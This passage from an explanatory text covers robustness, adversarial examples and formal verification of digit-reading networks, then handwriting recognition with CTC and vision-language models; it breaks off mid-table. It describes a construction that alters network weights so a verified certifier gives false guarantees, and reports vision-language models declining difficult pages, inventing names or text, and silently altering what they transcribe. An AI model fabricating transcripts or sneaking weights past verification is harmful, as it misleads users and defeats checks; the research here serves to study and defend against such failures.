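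This guarantee is much stronger than anything a heat map offers, but it covers less than the word "explanation" suggests. A limit of 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 grey levels, far too little to turn a blank pixel into an inked one. Pixels outside the set can be ignored only if they change by no more than that, and erasing a whole stroke there could still turn a 7 into a 1. The proof also doesn't show why the 114 pixels matter. Some may be blank paper, and the proof doesn't group them into a bar or a stem or identify which units respond to them. A formal explanation is defined only by the network's inputs and outputs, so two networks that give the same scores for every possible image have the same formal explanations, even if one detects strokes and the other compares the image with templates of whole digits.

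## Altered digits and formal proofs

The formal explanations in the last section rest on proofs about very small changes to an image. People who use a digit reader usually want to know, more broadly, whether it will read the next digit correctly. The usual evidence is its accuracy on held-out digits, which is an average over one source of data, or distribution. MNIST's digits come from two groups of American writers and were all scanned, shrunk and centred in the same way. A network that reads 99% of these digits correctly could still misread nearly every digit in some rare style, and that figure doesn't measure how well it reads digits from a different source.

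### New samples from nearly the same source

Even a careful attempt to collect more of the same data changes the distribution a little. One network made more errors on Yadav and Bottou's rebuilt MNIST digits than on the official ones. MNIST's own training and test sets also differ. *Failing Loudly* (2018) compared them statistically and found the clearest difference in the 6s, which lean slightly further to the right in the training set and are more open in the test set. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't seem to reduce accuracy.

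The effect is larger with photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports a large drop in accuracy on a newly collected test set, too large to come from random sampling. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) also found a drop, but the ranking of the networks stayed much the same. It offers a simple model of how both can happen, in which the old and new test sets contain different proportions of easy and hard images. Suppose network A gets 98% of easy images and 80% of hard ones right, and network B gets 99% and 90%. If a tenth of the images are hard, A scores 96.2% and B 98.1%. If three tenths are hard, A scores 92.6% and B 96.3%. Both networks lose accuracy and B stays ahead, though the new set contains no new kind of image.

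A drop like this doesn't necessarily come from a flaw in the network. According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), later work traced one large drop on a new test set mainly to a statistical bias in how its makers collected the images.

### Shifted, striped and thinned characters

A more direct test is to alter the images in known ways that don't stop people from reading them. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied 15 such alterations to the MNIST test set, including blur, fog, rotation, shifts, and a zigzag line drawn across the digit. A small convolutional network read 99.22% of the original digits correctly but only 91.21% of the altered ones on average, so its error rate rose about elevenfold. People could easily read most of the digits it got wrong.

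The network did worst on shifted digits, reading only 56.33% of them correctly. Convolutional networks usually end in fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position, and training on centred digits doesn't prepare those weights for strokes near the edge. These layers can therefore misread a shifted digit even though the feature maps before them respond to its strokes in the same way. The second-hardest digits were those replaced with their outlines. The network read only 67.17% of these, so its features probably depended on solid ink.

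Training on altered digits helps mainly with the same alterations. When Mu and Gilmer trained the network further on a single alteration, it read about 99% of digits altered in that way. They also trained on all but one of a longer list of 31 alterations and tested on the one left out. Average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Accuracy on shifted digits rose to 87%, perhaps because the training images included rotated, slanted and resized digits, but accuracy on digits with an inverted stripe down the middle fell from 91% to 75%.

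Networks with similar accuracy on clean images can also differ greatly on altered ones. Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026), in *uTHCD-C*, tested nine networks on handwritten Tamil characters from 156 classes. All nine were highly accurate on clean characters. The researchers then altered the images in ten ways, one of which imitates a thin pen by reducing each stroke to a line one pixel wide and then thickening it by a set amount. They divided each network's errors by those of a reference network and averaged the ratios over the alterations. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, scored 0.75, and MnasNet, a very small one designed for phones, scored 1.85.

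All these tests damage something the network relies on, but a test can also remove a clue that the network should never have used. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) built a version of MNIST in which the position of a single added pixel identifies the digit. At test time the pixel no longer matches the digit, and standard networks do very badly because they have learned to ignore the digit's shape. As with the ignored photographs in MNIST-CIFAR, ordinary held-out images wouldn't have revealed this, since they would have contained the same clue.

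### Adversarial examples

The alterations in MNIST-C are the same for every network. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a particular network give a wrong answer. The changes can be too faint for a person to notice.

Faint changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a weighted sum. Suppose a score adds up 784 pixels, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, and each pixel can change by 0.1 in either direction. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about √784 × 0.005 = 0.14. If every pixel moves in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92, which is 28 times as much. The effect of random noise is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a deliberate change.

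The standard defence is adversarial training. At each step, a program searches for the most harmful small change to each training image and trains the network on the changed image. This can make a network resist small changes without making it read digits more as people do. Mu and Gilmer cite a finding that a well-known MNIST network trained this way works largely by treating every pixel above 0.5 as ink and every pixel below it as blank. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 rarely moves one across the threshold, but fog or extra brightness can move the whole background across it. The table compares the ordinary network with an adversarially trained one.

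| Test digits | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.22% | 98.40% |
| Brightened | 97.32% | 44.64% |
| Fog | 91.68% | 65.21% |
| Inverted stripe | 91.47% | 62.54% |
| Outlines only | 67.17% | 79.76% |
| Average of 15 alterations | 91.21% | 80.06% |

The two networks also differ in design, so training may not explain the whole gap. But *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also found that adversarial training brought severe drops in accuracy on MNIST-C and no significant gain, while training with random noise clearly helped.

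Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples exploit faults in what a network has learned or real patterns that people don't see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued for the second view in 2019. They changed each training picture slightly until a network classified it as something else, then gave it that label, so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained on these pictures did much better than chance on ordinary test pictures with correct labels, so the slight changes must have carried information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues called such patterns non-robust features, because they predict the label but a small change to the picture can reverse them.

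*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes a different cause, superposition, in which features share units. In the earlier example, two units represent a cat face as (1, 0), a car front as (0, 1) and a keyboard as (0.7, 0.7). Traces of a cat and a car, each at half strength, add up to (0.5, 0.5). This matches the keyboard with a strength of 0.7 and the cat and car with only 0.5, even though there is no keyboard in the picture.

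In toy networks, Gorton and Lewis found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet-18 they showed only that adversarial training changes superposition, so the evidence that superposition causes adversarial examples is weaker for full-sized networks. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack into each layer. In artificial data where the non-robust features were known, the network dropped exactly those. If this explanation holds for real images, reduced superposition could be a by-product of robust training rather than the reason it works.

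Gorton and Lewis say researchers still don't agree on what causes adversarial examples. Ilyas's experiment makes it hard to dismiss all of them as meaningless errors. But a pattern that predicts the label in MNIST may have nothing to do with strokes. Testing on held-out digits can't reveal whether a network relies on such a pattern, because those digits contain it too.

### From searches to proofs

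If a search for adversarial examples finds nothing, either there are none or the search was too weak. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 60 test problems called SoundnessBench, whose designers hid harmful inputs where the usual gradient-based search would miss them. The best tool found 45, while a simple tool that relied on gradient-based search found none.

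A proof covers every input in a stated set, including those that no search would try. The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. Let x be an image, y the network's answer for it, and B a set of images around x. The network is locally robust at x if

f_y(x′) − f_j(x′) > 0 for every image x′ in B and every other digit j,

where f_j is the score for digit j. In words, the lead of the chosen digit over each rival never disappears. The set B might contain every image in which no pixel changes by more than some limit ε. It might instead limit the total (Euclidean) distance from x, or the number of pixels that change, while letting those pixels take any value. If the network misread x in the first place, local robustness only means that it misreads all of B in the same way.

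### Bounds on a small network

B usually contains far too many images to test one by one, so verifiers calculate bounds on the scores. The method is easiest to follow with one input and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.5, for x between −1 and 1.

Here x is the change to one pixel and y is the correct digit's lead. The proof succeeds if y is always above 0.

The simplest form of bound propagation calculates a range for each unit in turn. Since x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so does ReLU(x + 1). Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The lowest value of y these ranges allow is 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The proof fails, but the network may still be safe. The bound combines the smallest value of the first unit, which needs x = −1, with the largest value of the second, which needs x = 1, and x can't be both. Since y = x + 1.5 when x is negative and y = 1.5 otherwise,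 its true minimum is 0.5.

Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. For x from −1 to 0, the second unit is always 0 and the first is at least 0, so y is at least 0.5. For x from 0 to 1, the first unit is at least 1 and the second at most 1, so y is at least 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The two cases cover the whole range, so y never falls below 0.5. In this method, called branch-and-bound, a verifier calculates a bound, splits any case where the bound is too weak, and repeats.

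Leading tools also use tighter bounds that keep track of how each unit depends on the input. On this range, the graph of ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(x + 1) is exactly x + 1. Therefore

y ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 = (x + 1)/2 + 0.5 ≥ 0.5,

and no split is necessary. In larger networks, straight lines fit the ReLU curves less well, and splits are usually still necessary.

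The bounds get looser from layer to layer because each layer's bounds are computed from those of the layer before. The true range of y is 0.5 to 1.5, a width of 1, while the simple method gives −0.5 to 2.5, a width of 3. Suppose a later step computes y in two places and subtracts one copy from the other, so the result is always 0. The simple method would give −1 to 1 if it started from the true range, but it gives −3 to 3 from the loose one. Wider ranges also leave more ReLU units undecided, meaning their totals could be positive or negative, and each undecided unit loosens the next bounds further.

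Each undecided unit is also a place where the problem can be split into two cases, so 20 such units can produce about a million cases and 50 can produce about 10¹⁵. Branch-and-bound avoids most of these when one bound settles a large group of them, but the number of cases still grows exponentially in the worst case.

The difficulty of the proof depends on both the function and how the network computes it. For x between −1 and 1, the formula 1.5 − ReLU(−x) gives the same y with one hidden unit, and the simple method then finds the true range, 0.5 to 1.5, without any split. VNN-COMP had a set of 120 problems called ReluSplitter, which included networks made harder to verify by rewriting them to have more undecided units while computing the same function. The two leading tools solved all 120, while a basic tool that used straight-line bounds without splitting solved 52.

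### Five changed pixels

Limits on the number of changed pixels make proofs especially difficult, because the verifier must cover every possible choice of pixels. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *FOCUSBRANCH* that there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels from an MNIST image. Checking them at a million a second would take about four weeks for one image.

A straight-line bound can cover all the choices at once. If the lead is at least a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b, we can easily calculate how much each pixel could lower this sum by turning fully black or fully white. The worst five-pixel change lowers it by the total of the five largest amounts. But lines that must be valid for all 2.4 trillion choices fit the ReLU units poorly.

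FocusBranch, Deng and colleagues' verifier, splits the choices into groups for which the lines fit better. Each group has a set of pixels S and requires a certain number of the changes to fall inside S. FocusBranch can split a group by fixing the position of one more changed pixel or by replacing S with smaller, overlapping sets. For instance, if at least two of the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8 change, then every pair lies in {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} or {3, 7, 8}, so FocusBranch can check three groups instead of six pairs. Before it starts, it tries samples of different groups to predict which plan will be fastest. If bounds still can't settle a group with all five positions fixed, FocusBranch uses an exact but slow solver.

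With five changed pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones. The best earlier tool verified 42.5% and 61.4%. The convolutional figures combine digits with pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. On digits alone, FocusBranch verified 208 of 216 convolutional cases, or 96%.

These percentages cover only the images left after Deng and colleagues removed those that a known attack could make a network misread within the limit, so they don't give the share of all digits that are safe. The six fully connected networks read 598 of 600 digits correctly. For about 30% of those, the attack produced a wrong answer by changing five pixels or fewer, which left 421 candidates. FocusBranch proved 367 of them safe, or 61% of the 600.

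Verification is much harder with six changed pixels than with five. There are about 316 trillion ways to choose six pixels, and the share of candidate cases verified on fully connected networks falls to 56%. Deng and colleagues tried only three changed pixels on the largest digit network in the tests, which had 34,688 units. FocusBranch verified eight of the nine images.

### The 2026 verification competition

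The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on the same problems and similarly priced hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and thirteen took part in 2026. α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors, won both years. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving that the rule held or by finding an input that broke it. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

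The largest network was VGG-16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which allowed a change to only one pixel and others to every pixel. Some problems on much smaller networks were harder. One set used fully connected networks with seven layers of 250 units, trained on MNIST and two other image sets, and allowed about 30 seconds for each problem. The best tools left 28 of 180 problems unsolved. In another set, called "challenging certified training", α,β-CROWN left 22 of 60 unsolved, though the networks had only seven layers. Its designers had deliberately included problems that α,β-CROWN couldn't solve in 1,000 seconds. The difficulty of verifying a network therefore depends less on its number of parameters than on the size of the permitted change and the number of undecided units.

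Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems about small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's answers counted as correct because nobody produced an input that contradicted them, but it had ten incorrect results on other problems. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

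### Training networks to be provable

Engineers can also train a network to make proofs about it easier. In certified training, the cost function includes a bound on the error under the worst permitted change, often calculated with simple ranges like those above. Training then favours weights that keep the ranges narrow. In the small example, it would favour the version with one hidden unit over the version with two, although both compute the same function.

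Deng and colleagues took a fully connected network with 1,000 units and trained it further to resist changes to a few pixels. With five changed pixels, FocusBranch verified 47 of 68 candidate cases before this training and 61 of 70 after it.

Training with loose bounds usually lowers accuracy, because the bounds penalise many functions that are safe and so leave fewer useful functions for the network to learn. Ladner and colleagues give these figures for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training can exceed 95% accuracy. "Proved" means that the network classifies the image correctly and a verifier has proved that no permitted change alters the answer.

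| Network | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy | Proved | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |

For the larger change, accuracy is below 60%. The wide network may look less robust than the standard one only because the verifier's time limit left some images undecided. If all of those images turned out to be safe, the proved share would be 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one.

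On MNIST the cost can be small. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a digit network that was trained for provable robustness and still reads 98.40% of the test digits correctly. Its proofs use a single number L, a limit on how fast the lead can change as the image moves. An answer is safe within distance ε if

lead > L × ε.

With a lead of 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, so the answer can't change. This check takes milliseconds and succeeds for about 95% of the test digits at ε = 0.3. But a distance of 0.3 is small. It allows one pixel to change by 0.3, or all 784 to change by about 0.011 each, less than three of the 255 grey levels.

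### Proofs about numbers that computers don't use

Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so near one million it can store only multiples of 1/16. It stores 1,000,000.3 as 1,000,000.3125. Subtracting a million leaves 0.3125 instead of 0.3, so a rounding error that was negligible relative to a million is now 4% of the result.

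Murray used this effect to make a formally verified certifier give false guarantees. He added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test digits. The altered network read 98.33% of digits correctly, so an ordinary test would not have raised suspicion. For 24 of the approved digits, Murray found another image within the permitted distance that the network classified differently when run on a real computer.

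He found no such cases among the test digits for the unaltered network, which had false guarantees only for specially constructed images and at distances below about two millionths. As far as a search can show, rounding is therefore a minor problem for honestly trained networks of this kind. It is a serious problem if someone else supplies the weights.

To fix this, Murray calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere within the permitted distance, and requires a lead large enough to cover that too. The new certifier rejects all 24 false guarantees and, except on CIFAR-10, few of the others. The proof assistant Rocq checked the theory, but nobody has verified the Python program that applies it.

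VNN-COMP handles the problem with a rule for borderline cases. If an input breaks the property only when the organisers allow a numerical error of 0.0001, full points go both to the tool that found the input and to any tool that claims to have proved that no such input exists.

### No formal definition of a 3

Even better verifiers couldn't prove that a network reads every handwritten 3 as a 3, because nobody has a formal definition of "a handwritten 3". Attempts to write one fail for the same reasons that hand-coded rules for reading digits fail. Proofs therefore start from images that people have already labelled and cover only the images close to each one.

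These neighbourhoods leave out many harmless changes. Moving the thin stroke from the earlier example by one column completely changes 40 pixels. The Euclidean distance is √40, or about 6.3, which is 21 times the distance in Murray's proofs. Deng and colleagues allowed only three to six pixels to change. A network could pass both kinds of proof on every test digit and still misread almost half of the digits when they are shifted, which is how often the network in MNIST-C misread them.

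Larger neighbourhoods bring the opposite problem, because they start to include other digits. If changing five pixels can turn a particular 4 into a 9, a proof that no five-pixel change alters the network's answer of 4 also proves that the network will get that 9 wrong. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* treats keeping the same answer when the meaning of the image has changed as a weakness in its own right.

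Some researchers define the set of images by a realistic change instead of a distance. One group of problems in VNN-COMP tests whether an MNIST network still reads slanted digits correctly. A second network, trained on examples, produces the slanted images, and the proof covers every image it can produce from a given digit within a stated limit. Six tools solved all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. However, the proofs apply to real slanted digits only to the extent that the second network reproduces them accurately. Another group defines the set by the movement of a camera, with permitted movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

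Fast checks like Murray's can also run on each new unlabeled image as it arrives. They then guarantee that the network's answer is stable but not that it is right, so a network that classifies noise as a 5 could pass.

### Guarantees from understanding the network

If researchers understood how a network computes its answers, they might be able to prove something about all digits instead of one neighbourhood at a time. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with ideas from renormalisation, a method in physics for describing a system at a coarse scale and working out which fine details can be left out. For a network, this would give a simplified description and a limit on how much the omitted details could affect the answer. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't yet prove such a limit for any network.

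For the bilinear digit networks described earlier, a limit of this kind is easy to derive. Each score is a sum of terms λ(v·x)², and the eigenvectors v have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If the simplified description keeps only the terms with the largest eigenvalues, the omitted terms can change a score by at most

|λ*| × |x|²,

where λ* is the largest omitted eigenvalue in absolute size. Suppose |λ*| is 0.002 and |x|² is at most 100. Each score is then off by at most 0.2, so whenever the simplified description gives one digit a lead of more than 0.4, the full network must give the same answer. This holds for every image with that much ink or less, however far it is from any training digit. It is also a stronger result than the finding that dropping most eigenvectors costs less than 1% in accuracy, which is only an average over test digits.

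The example works because the network has a single nonlinear layer. With more layers, a small omission early on can grow. If each of five later layers can triple an error, 0.2 becomes almost 49, which is too large a limit to be useful. Adversarial examples show that faint details do change the answer in real networks, so this growth isn't just a result of pessimistic bounds. A network would probably have to be trained to keep small details from growing before such a description could guarantee much, and results from certified training suggest that this would reduce its accuracy.

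However, having many valid explanations for one network would matter less here than in the last section, because a guarantee needs only one simplified description with a proven limit on its error.

Even a perfect description of a network wouldn't supply the missing formal definition of a 7. Suppose someone proved that a network answers 7 exactly when its units for "top bar" and "slanted stem" are both active. To show that it reads every 7 correctly, they would also have to prove that those units are active for every bar and stem that people would recognise, and bars and stems have no formal definition either. Defining them by the network's own units would make the proof circular.

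## Handwriting readers in use

The networks described so far mostly receive one digit at a time, already cut out and centred. Letters, bank forms and court records come as whole pages, so a system that reads them has to find the lines and turn each one into text without knowing where one character ends and the next begins. It can also use the surrounding words to interpret ambiguous marks.

### Finding the lines

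*Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reader for court rolls written in heavily abbreviated Latin, mostly between 1272 and 1461. The reader's first network looks for baselines, the imaginary lines on which the letters stand. It scores each point on the page as a possible start, middle or end of a baseline.

A program then cuts out a strip around each baseline. If the lines are 100 pixels apart, the strip reaches 73 pixels above the baseline and 23 below it. The program shifts each column of pixels up or down until the baseline is level. These strips cut off some tall letters and include bits of the neighbouring lines. Even so, the word error rate was 4% lower with them than with an existing tool that traces an outline around each line and blanks out everything else. Zhang and colleagues had expected the tool to do better, and they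 suspect that the hard edge around the blanked-out area was part of the problem.

Court rolls have a simple layout, but for other manuscripts, people often mark the lines and their order by hand to train a handwriting reader. Penn Today's *Reading manuscripts in the digital space with handwritten text recognition* describes this practice at the University of Pennsylvania's libraries.

### Reading a line without cutting it up

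Cutting a line into characters before reading it causes many errors, as it did in the 1989 postal network. The cheque reader that LeCun and colleagues described in 1998 made more cuts than it needed, scored the pieces alone and joined to their neighbours, and chose the sequence with the best total. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves et al., 2006) introduced a method, usually called CTC, for training a network on whole lines without any cuts.

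*Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) explains the steps. For each narrow column of the strip, the network outputs a probability for every character and for a "blank" symbol that stands for no character. A program then merges repeated symbols and removes the blanks, in that order, to get the text. With a dash for the blank, cc–aat becomes "cat". Double letters need a blank between them, so hel–lo becomes "hello" but helllo becomes "helo".

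Each such row of symbols is an alignment. The word "cat" has 84 alignments over six columns, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. Training raises this sum for the correct text, so it needs only a transcript of each line, without the position of each letter. With 100 columns and 50 characters there are about 10⁴⁰ alignments, but a program can calculate the sum quickly by merging alignments that have reached the same point in the text.

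To see why the sum matters, suppose a strip has two columns, and in each the network gives the letter i a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6.

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Probability | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 0.36 | (nothing) |
| i | – | 0.24 | i |
| – | i | 0.24 | i |
| i | i | 0.16 | i |

The most likely single alignment is two blanks, which gives no text. But the three alignments that give "i" have a total probability of 0.64, so "i" is the better answer. This difference rarely mattered on the court rolls, where Zhang and colleagues found that taking the most likely symbol in each column worked about as well as a wider search.

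CTC treats the symbols in different columns as independent given the image, so it learns little about which letters tend to follow which. This is a serious weakness for reading court rolls, where i, n and m are usually one, two and three short vertical strokes, and the word "minim" would be ten nearly identical strokes in a row.

The usual remedy is to add a language model, a program that estimates how likely a piece of text is. Leaving out a correction for length, the combined score is

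score = p(text | image) × p(text)^α,

where α sets how much the language model counts. Take Selfridge's ambiguous letter again. Suppose the image gives TAE CAT a probability of 0.55 and THE CAT 0.45, and the language model rates THE CAT a thousand times more likely. With α = 1, THE CAT wins by about 800 to 1. But it would still win by 10 to 1 if the image favoured TAE CAT by 100 to 1, even if the writer really had written TAE.

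Zhang and colleagues lowered the word error rate from 20.6% to 17.8% with a simple language model that considers only pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it only on the transcripts of their own rolls. When they trained it on a Latin library of 215 million words instead, the error rate rose by 1%, presumably because literary and philosophical Latin is a poor guide to what court clerks wrote.

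### Readers that generate text

An encoder-decoder reader learns the language and the handwriting together. Its encoder turns the image of a line into a representation, and its decoder produces the text one piece at a time. At each step, the decoder receives the encoder's output and all the text produced so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Unlike a CTC reader, the decoder can output more characters than there are columns. It can also skip words or keep producing text after the handwriting ends.

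TrOCR, which Microsoft released in 2021, is a widely used reader of this kind. Its developers first trained it on 684 million lines of text from PDF files and then on 17.9 million artificial lines in handwriting fonts. Zhang and colleagues adapted a version already trained further on medieval and early modern handwriting. It got fewer words wrong than their CTC reader with its language model (16.3% against 17.8%) but more characters (6.9% against 6.0%). When its confidence was low, TrOCR often produced a grammatical Latin word unrelated to the case, so most of the letters were wrong too.

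General-purpose vision-language models, such as Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, also generate text from an image, but with a far larger language model. A user can upload a whole page and ask for a transcript without first running a separate program to find the lines or training the model on the collection. *ATR Teaching Resource* points out that the same model can also answer questions about the page or extract data from it.

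### Character error rate on one line

The usual measure of accuracy is the character error rate. Suppose the true text of a line is "sold 3 cows to Mr Hale", which has 22 characters including spaces, and two readers transcribe it:

| Reader | Transcript | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|
| A | sqld 3 cows t Mr Hale | replace q with o, insert o |
| B | sold 8 cows to Mr Hall | replace 8 with 3, replace the last l with e |

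Each transcript needs two character corrections, so both readers have a character error rate of 2/22, or 9.1%. Both get two of the six words wrong, a word error rate of 33%. But a person can see that "sqld" is a mistake and guess the right word, while nothing in B's transcript suggests that the number of cows and the buyer's name are wrong.

The rate can exceed 100% if a reader adds enough text. One reader turned "Fexo", a four-letter medicine name on a prescription, into a mathematical formula that needed 19 corrections, a rate of 475%.

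### Accuracy on historical and modern hands

That prescription comes from a test by the engineer Botao Deng, who wrote it up under the name Bato in *How Well Can OCR Read Doctor Handwriting in 2026?* He ran four open-source readers on 5,578 words cropped from prescriptions by doctors in Bangladesh. *RxHandBD* (Islam, 2026) describes the public dataset that the images come from. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (Guo, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) tested 13 readers on English and Chinese handwriting and on students' mathematics.

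Two more tests used historical documents. *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly*, a post in the historian's newsletter Generative History, reports results for about 10,000 words of English handwriting from the 18th and 19th centuries. Noble's *The new Text Titan I ter and how it compares to ChatGPT* compares a specialised reader from the transcription platform Transkribus with general models on a varied sample of historical pages.

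| Reader | Material | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | English hands, 18th and 19th centuries | 1.67% | 4.42% |
| CTC reader with language model | Medieval court rolls in Latin | 6.0% | 17.8% |
| Text Titan I ter | Historical handwriting, several languages | 10.8% | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The same historical handwriting | 35.0% | not given |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Difficult images of Chinese handwriting | 10.4% | 15.2% |
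| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Difficult images of English handwriting | 16.0% | 28.2% |
| GLM-OCR | Single words from doctors' prescriptions | 32.8% | 80.1% |

The rows mostly can't be compared, because the material affects the error rate at least as much as the reader does. On the English hands, Gemini 3 Pro came close to professional transcribers, who guarantee an error rate of 1% on legible text, according to Generative History. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same model 20 medieval cases without any help, it got fewer than 30% of the words wrong in only three. In nine it invented lines that weren't in the manuscript, and in two it produced nothing. Generative History also found that the newer Gemini 3.1 did slightly worse than Gemini 3 on the English hands, with an error rate of 2.30%.

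The gap between Text Titan I ter and Gemini 2.5 Flash comes partly from the scoring. General models often declined to transcribe difficult pages, and Noble counted each of these as 100% wrong. If a model declined a fifth of the pages and misread 10% of the characters on the rest, its average error rate would be 28%. The comparison also comes from the maker of one of the readers and predates Gemini 3. According to *Medieval Handwriting Recognition Workflow*, a historian in February 2026 got better transcripts of medieval registers from Gemini than from a Transkribus model trained on 60 documents of the same kind, though this was an informal judgement.

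In June 2026 the cooperative READ-COOP, which runs Transkribus, released Text Titan II, a model trained on more than 250 million words. *Introducing Text Titan II* (Prokop, 2026) reports that it makes about 47% fewer character errors on average than Text Titan I, which would reduce a 10% error rate to 5.3%. READ-COOP measured this on its own set of 2,016 pages, 81% of them handwritten, chosen to match what its users upload. Text Titan I ter had already cut errors by about 30%. If both figures are relative to the original Text Titan I, the newest model makes about 24% fewer errors than Text Titan I ter. The model's own page, *Text Titan II* (Transkribus, 2026), still advises that a dedicated model may do better on specialised scripts and some historical hands.

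The error rates that Guo and colleagues report are high partly because they removed the public images that Qwen2.5-VL-72B had read easily, leaving about 46,000 of 160,000. On the hardest student work, which averaged 13 lines of mathematics, even the best reader had a character error rate of 55%.

GLM-OCR, the best reader in the prescription test, got 32.6% of the words exactly right. PP-OCRv5 got 21.4% with only 5 million parameters, compared with GLM-OCR's 900 million, and two older programs got less than 3%. The test used single words, so the readers had no surrounding sentence to help them, and Bato neither trained them on medical words nor tested the large commercial models. The results therefore don't show how well the best available reader would do on a whole prescription. But they do show that a reader's knowledge of likely letter sequences can help or harm. GLM-OCR read "Ceftriaxone"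 perfectly where the others failed, but it turned "Zolfin" into "2016'u", while PP-OCRv5 got every letter of that word right except the last.

### Fluent text that isn't on the page

Readers with strong language knowledge make errors that look like correct text. Zhang and colleagues sort errors by the harm they do. A slightly misspelled word is easy to correct, and an incomprehensible one prompts the user to check the manuscript. A wrong word that fits the sentence is the most dangerous, because nothing in the text shows that it is wrong.

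They tested this by having Gemini correct their CTC reader's transcripts without seeing the images. Over the whole test set, the word error rate fell from 17.8% to 11.9%. In four lines of a difficult case that they examined closely, the CTC reader had made ten errors, one of them misleading. After correction there were four errors, three of them misleading. One was in a word that the CTC reader had got right, and which was especially clear in the manuscript. Four lines are a tiny sample, but they show how a transcript can become both more accurate and harder to check.

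Correction can also modernise or translate the text. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), a language model changed the correct Latin word "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores", and every pipeline with such a correction step scored worse overall than the same pipeline without it. A single reader can also change the text without a separate correction step. Guo and colleagues kept students' mistakes in their reference transcripts, but some models corrected them, which would hide the mistakes from a teacher marking homework.

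Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) studied 175 pages, mostly typewritten, from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship in *When Low CER is Not Enough*. The best vision-language model had a median character error rate of 1.72%, against 5.74% for the best traditional reader. But vision-language models sometimes added names to lists of people, or replaced one person or country with another where the page was perfectly legible. Most of them also produced plausible words for areas with no readable text, despite instructions to mark such areas as illegible. Different models produced different words for the same area, so the words can't have come from the page. The paper gives examples of these errors but doesn't count how often each kind occurs.

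*CHURRO* (2025) describes a similar case with handwriting, in which a model recognised an 18th-century Dutch page as a letter but couldn't read it, and transcribed it as "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter").

*Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compared TrOCR with Qwen on about 10,000 printed lines, most of them from the 18th century, after both were trained on similar material. Qwen had the lower character error rate, 0.60% against 1.05%, but sometimes silently replaced old spellings with regular ones. TrOCR kept the old spellings more consistently, so it may be the better choice for a historian of spelling, although one mistake more often led to others later in the line.

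The most direct measurement comes from *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026), which used clean images of Ancient Greek and Arabic text with the characters rearranged. The letters are clear but the words are mostly meaningless, so knowing the language no longer helps. The table gives the typical rise in character error rate, in percentage points, at the strongest scrambling.

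| | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
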